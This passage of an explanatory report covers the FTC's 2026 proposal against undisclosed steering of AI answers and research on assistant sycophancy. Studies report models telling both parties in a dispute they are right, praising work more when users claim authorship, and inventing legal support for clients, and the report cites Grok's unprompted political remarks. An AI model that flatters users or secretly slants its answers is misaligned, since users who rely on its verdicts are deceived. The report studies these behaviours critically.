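American regulators faced a similar problem when search engines began selling places in their results. In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained to the FTC that several search engines were presenting ads as ordinary results. The agency's staff took no formal action, but in 2002 they wrote to search companies advising them to distinguish paid results clearly from other results. They also wanted companies to explain "paid inclusion", where a site pays to be in the index without buying a particular rank. Charging businesses to supply product data to an assistant would be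 the modern equivalent.

The FTC returned to the subject in 2013 because the ad labels had become harder to notice. It wrote to two dozen search companies, including Google, Microsoft's Bing and specialised shopping and travel sites. The FTC reasoned that people ordinarily expect a search engine to rank natural results by relevance, not payment, so ranking a result even partly for money makes it advertising. It recommended distinct shading or a clear border, and an unambiguous label close to the ad. It also said that voice assistants would have to disclose paid results aloud, at a volume and speed that listeners could follow.

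This guidance fits OpenAI's current format well because the ad is separate from the answer, and OpenAI can label it and put a border around it. The guidance fits less well when payment has changed the answer itself. If a sponsor's payment moves a hotel from third to first in a paragraph of advice, or removes a sentence about its noisy rooms, there is no separate ad to label. The company would have to disclose that payment influenced the whole answer, and few users would want an answer like that.

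Atleson, then still at the FTC, addressed this case in a May 2023 post on the agency's business blog. He wrote that generated answers should clearly distinguish organic from paid content, and that people should know if an answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship. Like the 2021 post on biased algorithms, this post may no longer count as FTC guidance, but its reasoning rests on Section 5, as does the reasoning in the search letters.

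Legislators have mostly asked questions. In January 2026, soon after OpenAI announced its plans, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies with concerns about how advertising in chatbots would affect consumer protection, privacy and young users. The companies do not have to answer a letter from one senator, but a written reply would give investigators another specific statement to compare with a company's conduct, much as S&P's submissions to the SEC and Congress made its code harder to dismiss.

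European law may cover paid answers more directly, through the blacklist's ban on undisclosed paid rankings in search results. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses, which seems broad enough to include a chatbot's ordered list of three hotels. It is less certain whether a conversational request for advice counts as a search query. If it does, the ban would apply even to a company that had never promised independence.

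## The FTC's 2026 proposal on hidden steering of AI answers

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed in July 2026, would treat undisclosed steering as deception under Section 5. Undisclosed steering means designing a system to serve an aim that its users neither expect nor know about. On the FTC's theory, a company deceives its customers if it markets an assistant as striving for the best answer while secretly training it to promote a political view, even if nobody pays for the slant.

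The proposal goes beyond the FTC's earlier AI cases. Those mostly concerned claims about what a product could do, such as IntelliVision's and Workado's, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026).

### From a ranking of presidents to an executive order

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, had already tried something similar in July 2025. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which six chatbots had to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that such answers might violate Missouri's consumer protection statute and demanded internal records on how the companies shape their chatbots' answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had apparently declined to rank anyone. Bailey left for the FBI that September, and the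 letters do not appear to have led to a lawsuit.

They were an obviously weak start to a deception case because there is no agreed way to rank presidents on antisemitism, so nobody could show that the answers were false. A chatbot may also put a president last because of its training data, not because anyone told it to. The FTC's proposal avoids some of this difficulty by starting with what companies tell customers and what they design their systems to do.

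The proposal grew out of two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", two weeks after Bailey's letters. It covers only AI that federal agencies buy. According to *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory and unconscious bias, but also states that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

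The second, Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, did concern the private market. It aims to replace differing state laws on AI with a single national policy. Section 7 gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". Section 8 calls for a bill in Congress that would override conflicting state laws. The three advocacy groups infer from this that the order's drafters knew an agency statement could not override those laws. That inference is reasonable, though the administration may simply have wanted both a statement and a bill.

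The 90-day period ended in March, and the FTC's two commissioners approved the proposal on 1 July. In the announcement, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson invited businesses and consumers to report "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

### The FTC's argument

The FTC begins by saying that AI companies market their products as distilling all human knowledge and solving users' problems, and it quotes several companies. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from a technology policy think tank, reproduces the main quotations. Some of these claims would be easier to disprove than others.

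| Company | Words the FTC quotes | What might show them false |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" | Proof that it was not trying |
| Anthropic | "safe, accurate, and secure" | Far more errors than buyers would expect, or training that knowingly sacrifices accuracy |
| xAI | "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" | A hidden filter would contradict "unfiltered", but "truth-seeking" is much harder to test |

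The FTC infers from such material an implied claim by the whole industry. According to the passage Sayyed quotes, companies represent that they design their systems to give "the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. Because this claim is about the system's purpose rather than how often it succeeds, a secret instruction to put some other goal first contradicts it, but a wrong answer does not.

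The FTC then argues that people rely on this claim. It says that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept answers without checking them, and concludes that they trust the system to pursue their own objectives.

The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. Somebody who asks for help with a letter probably wants it to be polite and short as well as correct. But the FTC says companies are likely to deceive if they steer answers away from objectives "set by or reasonably expected by users" without an adequate disclaimer. This is the proposal's central sentence, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

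The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" when the model answers a factual question. The FTC also imagines a company that sacrifices accuracy for "equity" to avoid liability under a state law, one that quietly avoids politically inflammatory answers because of public pressure, and one that promotes its employees' political agendas.

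Under the proposal, a hallucination, meaning a false answer that results from the technology's limits, does not by itself violate Section 5. But a company that overstates its system's accuracy could still be deceptive, as Spencer Fane (2026) notes. Refusing to produce illegal content or to help with a cyberattack raises no issue.

A company's motive, such as profit or influence over public opinion, is irrelevant, so the theory is broader than its examples. It would also cover an assistant that secretly favours a sponsor, and perhaps one that flatters its users.

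Finally, a company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for or expect. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a clause in the terms of use is not enough, and a notice that users see once and can later find only in the fine print probably isn't either. The further the design departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

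### Why hidden aims are a consumer problem

There is a good case for the proposal's central idea, because a user can look up a date that an assistant got wrong but cannot find out what its developer rewarded in training. Borrowers who used LendEDU had the same difficulty, because the list of lenders did not reveal the emails about price. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a matter for consumer protection because people now use them for financial, legal and medical questions. It thinks the proposal is too narrow, because the FTC concentrates on deliberate manipulation and false claims by AI companies.

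Critics answer that competition already protects users, who can put the same question to several assistants and switch if they dislike the answers. ICLE mentions Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people in February 2024 after a public backlash over images that included German soldiers of the 1940s drawn as people of several races. The episode shows that companies respond to embarrassment, but people noticed the problem because the pictures were absurd. A slight slant in which facts an assistant mentions would be much harder to spot, and comparing assistants would not expose it if they all leaned the same way. Sayyed accepts a version of this point, writing that alternatives are not enough if a practice is undisclosed and difficult to detect.

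Hidden steering also happens. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation cite this and other Grok incidents in accusing the government of ignoring a favoured company's conduct. But the May 2025 incident is better evidence for the FTC's premise than the agency's own example about historical injustices, which Sayyed traces to a single news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

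The remedy is also fairly mild. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) stresses that the FTC asks for disclosure and does not ban the conduct outright. A company could openly sell a conservative or progressive assistant, or keep an unusual design choice as long as customers knew about it.

The critics accept much of this. Sayyed endorses the FTC's treatment of disclaimers and wants the FTC to extend its exclusion of honest errors to ordinary safety training. ICLE agrees that AI companies are subject to Section 5 and shares the administration's preference for a uniform national policy. The three advocacy groups, which want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. Most of the disagreement is about whether companies have promised neutrality and whether a government agency can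 judge if they have kept that promise.

### Have AI companies promised neutrality?

The FTC's evidence that consumers expect undistorted answers is thin. Its 90% figure comes from a Forbes article about an Anthropic report. Anthropic found that 8.7% of users check facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. Forbes subtracted that from 100% and reported that 91% of users do not check. The FTC then presented this share of users as a share of the time. The original figure also seems to count only checks made within the chat, so it would miss users who checked an answer elsewhere.

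Even an accurate figure would prove little about what people expect. Szóka and colleagues suggest that people who skip checking may be busy, lazy or not very interested. Sayyed adds that people may rely on a system while expecting its makers to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The figure is more useful for estimating the effect of a hidden slant, which will mislead more people if few of them check.

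A copy test would be better evidence. Researchers could show one group an assistant's product page and a control group the same page without the disputed phrases, then ask both whether they would expect the company to have trained the assistant to favour a political view without saying so. Suppose 80% of the first group and 75% of the second say no. The five-point difference would be weak support for an implied claim. But the result would help the FTC argue that silence is deceptive, because most people would have assumed neutrality even without the disputed phrases. The FTC has published no such test, and its proposal relies on both theories without separating them.

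The FTC could proceed without a survey, as it did against Kraft, if one company's advertisement made the claim reasonably clear. This approach works much less well when the FTC draws a single claim from several companies' web pages, especially since those pages differ. The three advocacy groups observe that "unfiltered" and "safe" are different promises, and that companies compete on this difference. In an actual case, the FTC would have to examine each company's statements separately.

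Critics also call the quoted lines puffery. Their best precedent is *Prager University v. Google*, a 2020 federal appeals court decision. PragerU, which makes conservative videos, complained that YouTube had restricted its videos despite advertising a commitment to free expression. The court held that statements such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" were opinion or puffery. The slogan "Meet your thinking partner", which the FTC also quotes, is at least as vague.

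The precedent applies less strongly to more definite statements. YouTube had expressed a value, whereas "accurate" describes a product, though not very precisely. OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it wrote that ChatGPT should not have political bias in any direction and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of its answers showed signs of any. Such an estimate is a factual claim that needs substantiation, and the evidence has to match what readers take "political bias" to mean.

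Szóka and colleagues object that the FTC never enforced even firmer promises by publishers. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* claimed to be free of political and religious "prejudice or bias of any kind". In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the agency's chair, declined because he saw no way to do so "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". This history is good evidence of how the FTC has used its discretion, but it does not show that publishers may say anything they like about how they work. If Fox had advertised that no political party ever saw its scripts in advance, an investigator could have checked that without watching its programmes.

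Szóka and colleagues also argue, in reply to the FTC's claim about aims, that a company that says it aims for the best answer has only expressed an aspiration. But a company's statement about its own aims can be false. When Yelp won its trial over "unbiased" reviews, the court relied partly on the lack of proof that Yelp wasn't trying to provide them. Internal documents showing that a company trained its assistant towards some other goal would supply such proof.

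A procurement rule proposed in June 2026 would require AI models sold to the government to be "neutral, nonpartisan" tools, so some companies may soon have to promise neutrality. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC could not treat such a promise as material merely because the company made it. That seems right, because the usual presumption of materiality is based on the idea that a company chooses to advertise what its customers care about. The presumption would apply if the company repeated the promise in its consumer advertising.

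### The missing definitions of accuracy and ideology

The FTC does not define accuracy. The three advocacy groups explain why accuracy is harder to define for a chatbot than for a system that reads medical scans. Doctors can establish whether a patient had a tumour, so anyone can count the system's mistakes. A chatbot gives one of a vast number of possible replies, and many requests have no single correct reply.

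There is also no untouched version of the model to compare with the altered one. A language model first learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. At that stage it is bad at conversation and may keep producing text after it should have stopped. Developers then train it further to respond helpfully, often by having people choose the better of two answers, which requires someone to decide what "better" means. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, makes the same point in its title and accuses the FTC of misunderstanding how companies build AI systems.

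The objection is strong against any attempt to measure how far a model has drifted from the truth, but weaker against the FTC's narrower idea of a hidden aim. If a developer instructs trainers in writing to mark down a correct answer because it is politically unwelcome, a court can see that this conflicts with a claim to be "accurate" without a general theory of accuracy. Cases are harder when the developer thinks its preferred answer is more accurate, as it usually will.

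The NCLC also disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Whether it does depends on the method. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The model is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants from group A (90%) but only 140 of 200 from group B (70%), because its training data included few people from group B. Its overall accuracy is 86.7%. If the developer adds more data on group B and the model now gets 170 of the 200 right, bias falls and overall accuracy rises to 89.2%.

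Now suppose the developer instead leaves the model alone and approves 20 group B applicants the model had rejected, to bring approval rates closer together. If 14 of them default and 6 repay, the change has made 14 correct decisions wrong and 6 wrong decisions correct, and overall accuracy falls to 86%. The FTC's warning about "equity" describes this second case. There may be good reasons for that choice, but a lender that bought the model for its accuracy would want to know about it.

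The FTC also does not define ideology. In a footnote, it concedes that the line is hard to draw and adds only that making a system put one ideological objective above everything else crosses it. Few developers would go that far. A mild preference, such as a habit of mentioning discrimination when a user asks about wages, is far more likely, and the footnote gives no guidance on it.

Sayyed and others complain that the FTC's examples point in one political direction. The FTC mentions equity, historical injustices and "left-wing ideology", the last in a quotation from a White House fact sheet. A rule against employees' political agendas could apply to employees of any party, so the text is not entirely one-sided. But the FTC gives no example of a company promoting conservative views or its owner's opinions, although examples involving Grok were available.

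Sayyed finds the same problem in what the FTC exempts. A hidden safety rule can frustrate a user's request just as a hidden commitment to equity can, so Sayyed thinks the FTC should require disclosure of both or neither, unless it has evidence that consumers expect only one. The exemption for refusals is probably easier to defend than Sayyed's argument suggests, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something has blocked the answer, while a user who gets a slanted answer has no reason to look for another. This defense does not cover a system that gives a worse answer for safety reasons and presents it as its best.

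### Colorado and the claim that Section 5 overrides state law

The executive order asked the FTC to deal with state laws, and the agency chose Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example. Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law prevails when a state law conflicts with it. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, so the FTC relies on an implied conflict. It reasons that a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with a federal ban on deceiving them.

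That is true but matters little unless some state law requires deception. Colorado's original statute never took full effect. According to PPC Land, xAI challenged it in federal court in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and the court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the statute or any amendment until the state had finished its rules and the judge had ruled. In May the legislature replaced the statute with a new one, which applies from 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

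The new statute covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems must notify the people affected. The statute also divides responsibility between developers and these businesses in discrimination suits under the state's existing laws. It does not cover systems that aren't intended for such decisions, so it would not normally apply to the FTC's main example of steering, a chatbot answering a question about history.

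The FTC's argument about incentives is better. A law can change a system's answers without mentioning them, because a developer who fears a discrimination suit may decide that the cheapest protection is to adjust the scores until every group has similar results. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the FTC warns that such steering may be deceptive even if a company does it to comply with state law. But the discrimination laws that create this incentive are older than the AI statute, and the developer is still free to tell its customers about the adjustment.

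The main flaw in the preemption argument is that a company can follow Colorado's law, disclose how this affects its system, and so satisfy Section 5 by the route the FTC itself describes. The two laws would conflict only if a state required a change and also prohibited the company from disclosing it. ICLE, a critic of state AI laws, knows of none that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5 as well.

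The FTC cites only one case on this point, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline Co.* (1988). Michigan had required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities. Section 5, by contrast, is a general ban that has coexisted for decades with similar state laws, many of which copy it.

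A policy statement is also the wrong instrument because it describes how an agency intends to enforce the law but does not bind companies or courts. To create a binding rule about deception, the FTC would have to follow a slower procedure with hearings and court review. The three advocacy groups cite the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce its 2005 policy statement on internet freedom against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order against Comcast in 2010 because the agency could not connect it to a duty that Congress had assigned. The comparison fits the claim about state law better than it fits deception, since the FTC can sue over deception under Section 5 whether or not it finishes the statement.

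Sayyed recommends replacing the whole discussion with one sentence saying that compliance with state law is no defence to deception. The groups that want the proposal withdrawn do not dispute that principle, and it would cover the FTC's legitimate concern.

### How far free speech protects an assistant's answers

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle, because it would limit the FTC even if the agency had excellent evidence about consumers. Critics rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies remove and rank posts. The Court reasoned that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts for its main feed. It held that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

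If that applies to a feed of other people's posts, it may well apply to answers a company's own system composes. ICLE thinks it clearly does, since developers choose the training material and set policies for the answers. Sayyed is more cautious, noting that the Court did not decide the question. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to a language model.

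*Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), an older decision about search engines, supports the same conclusion. Activists in New York accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of leaving pro-democracy material out of its results. Judge Furman, who was also handling the states' cases against S&P that year, ruled for Baidu because choosing and ordering results involves protected editorial judgment. Baidu could therefore lawfully hide pro-democracy material from American users.

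Neither case involved a broken promise to customers, however. Texas wanted to change what the platforms showed, and the activists wanted the same of Baidu. If Baidu had advertised that it never removed political results, its users could have challenged the advertisement without asking a court to rearrange the results. The California court made this distinction when it let the suit over Yelp's description of its filter proceed. PragerU accused YouTube of breaking promises, but lost that claim because the promises were too vague, not because the Constitution protected them.

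The FTC's case against Agora Financial, the publisher of a book on reversing diabetes, shows how a court can separate a book's ideas from the claims made to sell it. In 2020 a federal judge declined to assess the book's medical theories but found two actionable misrepresentations in its advertising. Agora had said that the book's method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", but the judge could tell from the book itself that part of the method dealt only with diet. Agora had also said that the method was "scientifically proven", although nobody had tested it.

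Szóka and colleagues discuss the Agora case at length and think it helps AI companies. They argue that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without deciding what is objective. Whether they are right depends on what a company promises. If a company advertises that it gives its assistant no instructions about abortion, the FTC can test the claim by reading the assistant's instructions. But if it advertises that the assistant's answers on abortion are balanced, the FTC would have to decide what balance requires, and the critics are surely right that a government agency should not do this.

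Szóka and colleagues recognise a second limit to their argument. If a user asks for product advice and a hidden financial interest shapes the answer, the answer may be commercial speech, which has less protection, and the FTC can treat it as deceptive. The constitutional objections are therefore much weaker when the FTC targets steering like LendEDU's and Trivago's than when it targets political slant, which the FTC emphasised.

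They also challenge the FTC's view that motive does not matter. They point out that speech generally counts as commercial only if the speaker has an economic motive, and conclude that the FTC has to prove one. But they confuse the motive for slanting answers with the motive for advertising. The FTC would have to attack the advertisement, and a company that advertises a paid assistant has an economic motive for doing so, whatever its reason for slanting the answers.

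The disclosure the FTC wants raises a separate problem because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, so a company could hardly object to telling users that its assistant declines to rank politicians. But it would have good grounds to object if the FTC made it announce that its assistant was not "designed to give the best answer possible". Its developers presumably believe their choices improve the answers, so the company would have to take the government's side in a dispute about its own product.

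Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest requiring more neutral disclosures instead, such as the sources of training data or the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation). A system prompt already exists, so publishing it does not force anyone to profess a belief. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. Publishing them would reveal an instruction like the one behind Grok's remarks on South Africa, but not an aim a developer built in through training, which is the kind of steering in the FTC's main example.

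These groups also fear informal pressure, because a company may change its answers to avoid an expensive investigation even if it would win in court. They contrast the government's treatment of xAI, which received a $200 million defence contract soon after one of Grok's worst episodes, with its treatment of Anthropic, which Trump called a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using. The FTC is not responsible for defence contracts, so the contrast does not prove that it would enforce the policy unevenly, but a vague standard would allow it to. The groups add that a future FTC could use the same power to demand changes to what assistants say about vaccines or the climate, which should also worry the proposal's supporters.

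### The proposal after the comment period

The comment period closed on 31 July. Agencies do not usually ask for comments on a policy statement, and BCLP calls the FTC's decision to do so "curious". TechFreedom had urged the FTC in March to ask for comments.

Commenters differed mainly in how much of the proposal they would keep. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations (*AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200*, 2026) asked the FTC to withdraw it, as did the NCLC. ICLE and Sayyed asked for substantial revisions. Sayyed also suggested that the FTC first use its power to demand information from companies, to find out what they promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering the proposal describes occurs.

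The FTC's notice in the Federal Register was still labeled "Proposed policy statement" at the end of August. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have issued a final or revised version or brought a case on this theory. Even with a final version, the courts would decide the main questions, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

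The draft may still influence companies. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* (2026) advises them to consider whether their public statements about accuracy match what they train their models to optimise, and whether they record how they choose between competing objectives. Such records would help an honest company substantiate its claims, but would also give an investigator the kind of internal evidence that damaged LendEDU and S&P.

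## How far assistants' advice shifts with the user's stake

An AI assistant's advice can be biased even if no advertiser pays for it and no developer has a political aim, because the assistant may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, flatter or side with its user. Its advice would then depend on the user's stake. The tenant and the landlord who argued over the broken washing machine would each be told that the other must pay. Researchers can't detect this from one conversation, since either answer may look reasonable by itself, so they change who is asking, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare the answers.

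### Counting the disputes that both sides win

In a hypothetical test, a researcher puts 100 disputes between tenants and landlords to an assistant twice, once as the tenant and once as the landlord. The assistant sides with the tenant in 70 disputes when the tenant asks, and with the landlord in 65 when the landlord asks. A fair assistant could produce either figure but not both, because they add up to 135 favourable verdicts in 100 disputes. In at least 35 disputes, the assistant told both sides that they were right.

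The actual number could be higher, because the totals do not determine how the verdicts pair up:

| Outcome of the two conversations | Fewest possible contradictions | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hear that they are right | 35 | 50 |
| Both sides hear that they are wrong | 0 | 15 |
| The tenant wins both times | 35 | 20 |
| The landlord wins both times | 30 | 15 |

Both columns show 35 more disputes in which both sides were told they were right than in which both were told they were wrong. This gap measures the tilt towards the user. An assistant that tossed a coin would also contradict itself often, but its gap would be close to zero, because it would tell both sides they were right in about 25 disputes and both that they were wrong in about 25.

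The researcher also has to compare the two answers given in each dispute. Suppose each side of 100 disputes consults an assistant, and it backs each side in half of that side's conversations. It may be consistent, favoring the same side of a dispute whoever asks, or it may tell both sides they are right in 50 disputes and both that they are wrong in the other 50.

The same method works for feedback. A tester can submit a poem once as their own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the praise changes.

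### How much more often assistants approve than people do

The best-known study compares assistants with people instead of swapping sides. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They measured how often an answer endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

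The study used 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. It also used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Readers had found the writer at fault in all 2,000. Fortune (2026) quotes a human reply explaining to someone who had left rubbish in a park without bins that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home.

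The paper mainly reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean percentage points. On the general requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the technology news site The Decoder puts the models 38 to 55 points higher. The average model therefore endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the answers that took a clear position. For the median model, though, only 885 of the 3,027 answers counted as clear, so the figure does not describe everything users would read. The models also affirmed the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and, among clear answers, endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

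These results show that assistants are lenient, but not that they are biased towards the user, because an adviser who excused everybody, including the user's opponents, would score just as high.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who used the critical one, an increase of 25%, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger.

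Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

No group received neutral advice, so the experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after one conversation, and participants may have behaved differently later.

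### What happens when researchers swap the sides

In *ELEPHANT*, much the same team (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a test closer to the case of the tenant and the landlord. They took 1,591 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged not at fault by readers, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked 11 models for a one-word verdict on each version. In one pair, a daughter refused to help her mother, who had said "you know nothing". Gemini found the daughter not at fault and the mother at fault, while GPT-4o found each of them not at fault when she was the one asking.

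On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

Two studies from November 2026 repeated the test on newer models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used the same 1,591 pairs with GPT-5.4-mini. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used 1,000 of the pairs and asked each question through both the developer interface (API) and the consumer app. The table combines their results with those from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 tests of the older models.

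| Model | Both sides cleared, developer connection | Both sides cleared, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 22% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 25% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% | not tested |
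| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

OpenAI's models became much more consistent between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but there is no general trend towards consistency. The consumer apps matter most for claims made to the public. Three of the four contradicted themselves about twice as often as the same model did through the developer connection. Klem and Peters suspect that companies give their apps instructions that make the assistant warmer, but the researchers could not see any such instructions. DeepSeek's app contradicted itself less often than its model did through the developer connection, for reasons that are also unclear. A company that tested only the developer version could therefore badly misjudge what its customers receive.

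Klem and Peters collected these verdicts in May 2026. OpenAI had already replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as the app's default model, so they had to select it manually. Companies have released newer models since.

The score counts the disputes that both sides win without subtracting those that both sides lose. This is a weakness, because a coin toss would score 25%, higher than several of the models did. But chance does not explain the apps' results well. When Klem and Peters put each pair to the apps three times, the result was the same every time in 91% of cases, while coin tosses would have agreed in about 44%. Something in the two versions of the story was therefore changing the verdicts.

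Something other than the user's stake may explain the shift in advice. GPT-4o rewrote every story from the other party's side, which changes the emphasis and perhaps some of the facts. Cheng and colleagues reason that a person with consistent values would support only one side, but a person who heard each story separately might also believe whoever was telling it. Sometimes neither party to a quarrel has done anything very wrong, although Reddit's readers had picked a side in these cases.

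A smaller experiment avoids most of these problems. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 60 disputes, each with a fixed set of facts and one paragraph from each party. Every prompt includes both paragraphs. The researchers swap only the labels "me" and "them" and the order of the paragraphs, then measure how likely the model is to answer "You" or "Them". If the model is more likely to support a position, such as washing the dishes straight after dinner, when it is labelled "me", the user's stake is the only plausible reason.

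The researchers in this experiment also tested a remedy, letting two models consult a copy of themselves that had not been told which party was the user. The models mostly adopted the copy's decisions, which brought their own into line with those of a model that was never told. Blinding seems to work better than rewriting the user's story in the third person. When Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of the pairs, down from 40%, and a large Llama model did not improve. This is probably because a third-person story still gives only one party's account.

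*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) proposes a similar design for questions with a correct answer. It compares the model's answer when the user has bet a friend about a fact with its answer when two of the user's friends have made that bet with each other. This separates siding with the user from a lack of knowledge, which would be the same in both cases.

### The user's own work, and the client's side of the case

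Assistants also seem to give more positive feedback on work when the user claims to have written it. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without a statement that the user had written them, and had another model judge which feedback was more positive. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive when the user claimed authorship in 79.5% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected from an impartial reviewer. When the user denied having written the piece, the figure was 45.6%.

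The user's stated opinion of the work affected feedback more than authorship did. Feedback was warmer in 94.7% of comparisons when the user said they liked the work, and in 2.2% when they said they disliked it. A developer can reduce but not remove the effect by instructing the model to judge independently. With such an instruction, claiming authorship still produced warmer feedback in 64.4% of comparisons, and the model still cleared both sides in 19% of the Reddit disputes.

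*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also isolates the user's influence, by having a model assess an act as an outside evaluator and then answer the person who did it. Across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answers to users were systematically more agreeable or more non-committal than the independent assessments. This weakens any defence that a model simply has lenient values, because the same model applied stricter ones as an outside evaluator.

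In legal advice, the bias is more elaborate than flattery. *DLawBench* (2026), a test built on legal consultations, compares the client's account with the court record. Some models started from the client's understanding of the dispute, then used real legal knowledge to support it or invented support that favoured the client. Someone who read only the consultation might think it had gone well, because the advice addressed the client's concerns and sounded competent.

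Assistants may side with users more in longer conversations. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), simulated users discussed opinions with 13 models, and the share of verdicts that matched the user's side rose from 22% to 71% over the conversation. Some of that rise may be harmless, since a model can start out neutral and then change its verdict in response to a good argument. But the result suggests that the one-question tests on Reddit disputes could understate the problem for people who discuss an issue at length.

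### Serving a user without bending the verdict

Much advice should change with the user. A tenant and a landlord need different information about their rights, and a family of six needs a different washing machine than a student does. If the landlord mentions a lease clause that the tenant left out, the assistant has different facts and may properly reach a different verdict.

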